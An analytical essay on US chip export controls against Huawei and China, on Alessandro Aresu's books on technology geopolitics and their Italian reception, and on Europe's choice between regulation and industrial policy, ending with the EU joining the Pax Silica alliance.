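Huawei's annual reports show a delayed but severe effect. Revenue rose from 859 billion yuan in 2019 to 891 billion in 2020, partly because the company had stockpiled chips, then fell to 637 billion in 2021. Revenue from phones and other consumer products halved that year. Some of that drop came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, which also could not get chips while Huawei owned it. By 2024 total revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan.

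Huawei's recovery became visible in August 2023, when it released the Mate 60 Pro. The research firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, itself on the Entity List since December 2020. SMIC had made the chip with DUV machines and repeated exposures. Perulli had called ASML's EUV machines necessary for chips below 7 nanometres. That remains roughly right if it means they are needed to make such chips cheaply and in large numbers.

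Huawei now sells AI processors, under the name Ascend, as well as phones. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports a claim by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, that these processors outsell Nvidia's in China. Huawei faces less competition there because American rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of the country. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, roughly estimates that Huawei's 910C performs 60–70% as well as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, when running language models. By one measure of raw speed, the 910C reaches about a seventh of the newer B300. Huawei compensates by connecting very large numbers of chips. The main drawback is the number of chips this requires, though it also uses more electricity.

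Huawei does not have enough Ascend AI chips. Its next processor, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that the company has brought the version for training AI models forward by nine months while admitting that supply cannot keep up with demand. Some earlier Ascend chips were not Chinese-made. In 2024 TechInsights found TSMC silicon inside one, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. The silicon had apparently come through another Chinese customer.

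### Apple and Yangtze Memory

Export controls do not normally forbid American companies to buy from China. The public record suggests that Apple faced pressure not to buy Yangtze Memory's chips, rather than the government order that Perulli describes. Apple had been testing the chips for iPhones, and members of Congress from both parties attacked the plan. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department put Yangtze Memory on a list of buyers whose use of American goods it could not verify. Nikkei reported ten days later that Apple had shelved the purchase. The department added Yangtze Memory to the Entity List in December.

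Apple had good reasons to give way without an order. Working with a supplier means sharing technical specifications, which can require a licence, and a supplier that loses access to American machines may soon be unable to deliver. The episode supports Aresu's view of political capitalism better than Perulli's version does, because a company doesn't need an order if it can see what its government wants and guess what comes next.

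### Do controls stop China or delay it?

The evidence so far suggests that the restrictions have caused a fairly long delay. TSMC began mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018, and SMIC's 7-nanometre chip appeared in a Huawei phone five years later. TSMC reached 5 nanometres in 2020, and TechInsights judged in late 2025 that SMIC's next process still did not match TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The manufacturing gap has therefore not narrowed, although nobody can know how wide it would be if SMIC had received its EUV machine in 2019.

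The controls also gave Chinese companies a protected market. Hart reports that revenue at Biren, a small maker of AI chips, rose by nearly 2,000% in a year to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, as Chinese technology companies turned to domestic suppliers. Pierleoni describes a third state chip fund of almost $50 billion, aimed at weak points such as lithography and design software. Chinese factories had little reason to buy inferior Chinese machines before the controls, but now they often have no choice, and their engineers help the suppliers improve.

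In his essay on Chang, Aresu calls the American effort against Japanese chipmakers in the 1980s the first semiconductor war. Washington used subsidies, a research consortium and tighter control of foreign investment, and it won within a political order in which Japan was subordinate to the United States. (Aresu writes that the United States was subordinate to Japan, evidently by mistake.) China is under no such constraint, so the United States can deprive it of a machine but cannot make it stop trying to build one.

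Perulli doubts that the controls can hold China back. His best evidence is a forecast that in 2025 China would produce 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, against 40,000 in the United States. The figures come from *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*, a 2021 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which projected them from earlier enrolments. The study also found that China's lead would exceed three to one if the American total excluded foreign students, many of whom are Chinese. The figures are strong evidence of China's long-term capacity for research, but weaker evidence of its capacity to make chips. Doctorates in unrelated fields do not help with chipmaking, and much of what ASML and TSMC know comes from decades of running machines.

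Later trade data undercut another of Perulli's examples. He cites a 90% fall in semiconductor exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine as a sign of how effective sanctions can be, but the data showed chips reaching Russia through China, Hong Kong and other intermediaries. Controls on chipmaking machines are much harder to evade than controls on the chips they produce, because ordinary chips are small and easy to resell, while an EUV machine weighs as much as a large aircraft and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running.

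China has chokepoints of its own. Perulli mentions its strength in "rare earths" but wrongly gives lithium and cobalt as examples. Rare earths are seventeen metals, several of them vital for the strong magnets in electric motors and weapons. China refines around 90% of the world's supply. Pierleoni adds that China controls about 95% of the output of gallium and germanium, two other metals used in some semiconductors, though other estimates for germanium are lower. Beijing began requiring export licences for both in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024.

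In April 2025, during a tariff fight with Trump, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it could not get magnets. That October Beijing announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain foreign-made products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The rule closely resembled the one Washington had used against Huawei. Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later. China suspended the October rule for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule of its own, which had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

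## How was the book received in Italy, and what is disputed?

Few reviews of *Il dominio del XXI secolo* are available online. The sociologist Paolo Perulli wrote the most substantial one for Doppiozero in February 2023. He calls the book the best study of geopolitics in Italy today and says that it reads like a novel. In his view, Aresu's training in philosophy gave him the right concepts, dominion and power, for understanding the present phase of globalisation.

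Perulli is a sympathetic reader. Aresu mentioned Perulli's research on creativity when he spoke to Reda in 2024, and Doppiozero has also published Aresu's writing. One friendly review cannot show how Italian readers in general received the book. Aresu's later books drew more criticism, much of it from Perulli, but only some of it applies to the 2022 book.

### What is left of democratic politics?

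Perulli does raise one serious worry in his review. In a passage Perulli considers central, Aresu argues that technological progress ties industries to the decisions of state officials instead of freeing them, and that even climate change becomes a variable in national security. Perulli asks what then remains of democratic politics, and what "value" the West would still be defending against China's bureaucracy. He finds in the book the answer that national security sets the pace of world politics and that every large democracy will use it more and more.

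That is a forecast, and it does not answer Perulli's question of whether citizens can still control what their governments do in the name of security. Aresu came closer to an answer in *De-risking and tech supply chains* (geopolitique.eu, 2023), the English version of his working note, where he calls the United States "a democratic variety of political capitalism". He disagrees with the economist Branko Milanovic, who classes the United States as liberal capitalism and China as political capitalism. Aresu objects that "liberal" does not help us understand a state with an $886 billion defence budget, the world's largest system of sanctions and very intrusive screening of foreign investment.

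The disagreement is partly about definitions. In *Capitalism, Alone* (2019), Milanovic defines political capitalism partly by the absence of a binding rule of law, so his definition excludes the United States. Aresu's definition is more useful for explaining why a Dutch or Korean company has to follow decisions made in Washington. Milanovic's works better for Perulli's question, which depends on whether anyone can make the state obey its own laws, as companies have repeatedly done in American courts.

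### Powerful people and missing workers

Perulli's main objection to the later books is that their portraits of powerful individuals leave too little room for the rest of society. Reviewing *Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale* in *Aresu*, Perulli (2024) wrote that it presents the founders of TSMC and Nvidia as heroes of capitalism who want no unions in their way. He found the pages on Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel disappointing, and regretted that the book shows no concern that AI could deepen inequality, spread disinformation and use up natural resources. He still called it an important book.

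Perulli (2025) was harsher about Aresu's *La Cina ha vinto*, which presents China through Wang Huning, a political scientist who has advised its last three presidents. In *La Cina ha vinto?*, he compared the book's style to the soap opera *Dynasty*. Aresu dedicates the book to the Chinese researchers and workers who made digital life possible, but Perulli found nothing in it about the people who assemble phones in Shenzhen, the employees who work twelve hours a day, six days a week, or the migrants without urban residence rights, whom he puts at about 300 million.

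Giuntini admired the book for its close attention to companies, investment funds and government agencies. He thought Wang was a good central figure because Wang's career shows how Chinese intellectuals deal with power, and he noted that Aresu does not hide China's debt, ageing population or social tensions. The two reviewers largely agree about what is in the book but disagree about whether a study of who commands is enough.

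Perulli did not make this objection to *Il dominio del XXI secolo*, and his summary of the book gives more space to laws, sanctions and supply chains than to any person. The book still risks giving individuals too much weight, above all Morris Chang. Chang's life helps explain why TSMC exists, but the company's lead also depended on the economics of foundries, Taiwan's government and Apple's orders. Aresu covers these too in his essay on Chang, so he does not seem to think that great men explain everything.

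The complaint about workers is harder to answer. Aresu told Reda that only two questions about AI are truly political: American antitrust policy and the relationship between capital and labour. He included the second because digital life would not exist without the huge workforces of Foxconn and similar companies. He also said he had no specific expertise on work. That is a gap for someone who studies supply chains, because wages, working conditions and the supply of technicians affect where a factory can operate.

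### Comparison with *Chip War*

Chris Miller's *Chip War* covers much of the same material and reached far more readers. Squatrito, who reviewed it for St. Antony's International Review, notes that it was a New York Times bestseller and the Financial Times business book of the year for 2022. Miller tells the history of one industry, from the first transistors to the present contest over Taiwan.

In a review for the Italian research centre Geopolitica.info, Staglianò (2024) singles out Miller's explanation of the Cold War. The Soviet Union had its own version of Silicon Valley in Zelenograd, but its officials thought copying American chips was the best way to keep up. Copying had worked for nuclear weapons but failed for chips, because Soviet factories never learned to develop the next generation themselves.

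Aresu gives more weight than Miller to the state's legal powers, and follows them into batteries, drones and social media as well as chips. Miller is probably the better guide to how the world came to depend on so few chipmakers, and Aresu to how a committee in Washington can stop the sale of a Korean chipmaker. In his working note, Aresu lists *Chip War* among the general books that help explain the industry, so he evidently does not see the two books as rivals.

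Squatrito mainly criticizes Miller for paying too little attention to other players, such as the European Union and India. Aresu writes a good deal about Europe, most of it unflattering.

### Should Europe build first or regulate first?

Aresu told L'Unione Sarda that Europe has some outstanding companies but "is not a true political actor". He called its institutions slow and said they sometimes make the mistake of wanting to regulate a technology before thinking about developing it.

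His working note gives a legal reason for Europe's weakness. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. As more of the economy is treated as a security matter, more decisions fall to 27 governments with different interests. Europe has also not followed through on proposals. In 2019 EU officials floated a €100 billion fund to back companies that could compete with American and Chinese digital giants, and in 2023 Europeans were again debating whether to create a sovereign wealth fund.

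Aresu recommended more capital for growing companies and better technical education. He also proposed a "Committee on Stupid Regulation", made up of technology entrepreneurs and researchers who had successfully founded companies. The committee would determine whether European rules really do burden innovation. If they did not, he wrote, it was time to drop the stereotype.

By the following year Aresu had made up his mind, telling Reda that it makes no sense for Europe to be a regulatory power because its market is shrinking as a share of the world's. He said Europe should instead identify and defend its industrial niches, such as advanced electronics, industrial gases and chemicals, with more investment and fewer rules. In Giornale di Brescia's *Aresu* (2026), an interview from November, he added that Europe no longer produces any leading-edge chips, and that its good position in power electronics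 is exposed to the crisis in its car industry. The claim about leading-edge chips is slightly overstated, since Intel has made chips with EUV machines in Ireland since 2023, but Intel is American and has started its newer processes elsewhere.

Aresu's view of AI risk makes early regulation look less urgent. He told L'Unione Sarda that he saw no imminent danger of technology "rebelling", as in the *Terminator* films. In 2024 he told Reda that companies use apocalyptic talk to divert attention from other problems, claiming that only they can handle the great danger and that everyone else should leave them alone. He granted that apocalyptic stories have one use, making people think about how much energy data centres need. His argument does not settle the case for early rules, because an AI system can do harm through ordinary errors without rebelling.

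The best-known case for European regulation comes from Anu Bradford, a Finnish-American law professor at Columbia University. She coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread without any treaty. A company that wants to sell to Europe's roughly 450 million consumers has to meet European standards, and it applies them everywhere if making a separate version for other markets costs more than it saves. For example, after the EU required a common charging socket for phones, Apple put USB-C on the iPhone 15 worldwide in 2023.

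Aresu told Reda that this theory is wrong and a waste of time and energy. His argument about Europe's shrinking share of the world market is weaker than he thinks, because a company can hardly abandon a large and rich market just because others are growing faster. A better objection is that companies can often offer different versions of their software in different regions. In 2024 Apple released several new AI features on iPhones in the United States but held them back in Europe, blaming EU competition rules.

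Bradford has also disputed that regulation explains Europe's lack of technology giants. She blames fragmented markets, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure and a weaker ability to attract talent. Aresu says much the same about capital and talent. He told Reda that American money had financed innovative companies while European money went into property and companies that did not innovate. His harshest example is of German carmakers who assumed the Chinese would keep buying their cars indefinitely, a business mistake that had little to do with regulation.

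Testoni, who reviewed the 2024 book for an Italian librarians' journal, accepts Aresu's severe picture of Europe as "all true" but rejects his conclusion. She expects a prudent and ethical approach to AI to slow Europe down, but says that as an EU citizen she considers that approach non-negotiable. Data on European competitiveness cannot settle this disagreement, because Testoni is willing to accept the consequences that Aresu warns about.

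### The test of Pax Silica

The EU's decision in 2026 to join Pax Silica tests both views in practice. The United States launched this alliance in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI infrastructure.

In *Pax Silica*, Perugini (2026) reconstructs how the EU came to join the initiative. In March the ambassadors of the 27 member states rejected the European Commission's first request for permission to negotiate. France called the initiative an attempt to "colonise Europe", while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a common front with Washington. The ambassadors agreed in early June. On 23 June the Commission, Germany and Greece signed in Washington, and the Netherlands signed separately the same day.

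According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*, some EU governments feared that the United States would try to divide them, so the European Commission promised to consult them regularly and maintain European unity. The declaration is not legally binding, and the Commission stated that joining would not affect the EU's freedom to regulate or its rules on export controls and foreign investment. The Commission also planned to ask Washington to confirm that Europe would get advanced chips without export restrictions.

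Aresu's low opinion of Europe as a political actor holds up fairly well. The member states were divided, and three of them signed in their own names as well as through the Commission. Europe's most valuable asset in this field is ASML, and the Dutch government decides on its export licences. But the 27 governments reached a common position within about three months, and France's resistance won some safeguards.

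The episode also shows a limit of the Brussels effect. European officials took care to protect their right to make rules, which suggests that they still value it. But those rules give Brussels leverage over companies that want to sell in Europe. Brussels can't use them to make an American official approve a chip export, so the Commission had to ask for a promise. Aresu's industrial niches are more useful here, because a country that supplies something the Americans need can bargain.

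The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents such cooperation as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty". The Commission had recently adopted a package of measures with that aim, including a second Chips Act. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* called the timing awkward, since the sovereignty agenda was meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, including American ones. The two policies are compatible if Europe uses the years of American supply to build its own capacity, but the 2019 investment fund is not an encouraging precedent. The argument with Washington has continued, and in November Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported new opposition to American plans for the alliance.

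Perugini is mainly troubled by how few Europeans knew about the decision. Anyone could follow the negotiations through public sources. But in the weeks before the signing, he writes, only specialist outlets such as Euractiv and Euronews covered the dispute between governments in detail, and Le Monde, the Financial Times and the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung did not cover it. The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, was due to approve the decision on 8 June without debate. This partly answers Perulli's question about democratic politics. Elected governments argued over the alliance and followed the proper procedure, but most voters had no chance to take part.
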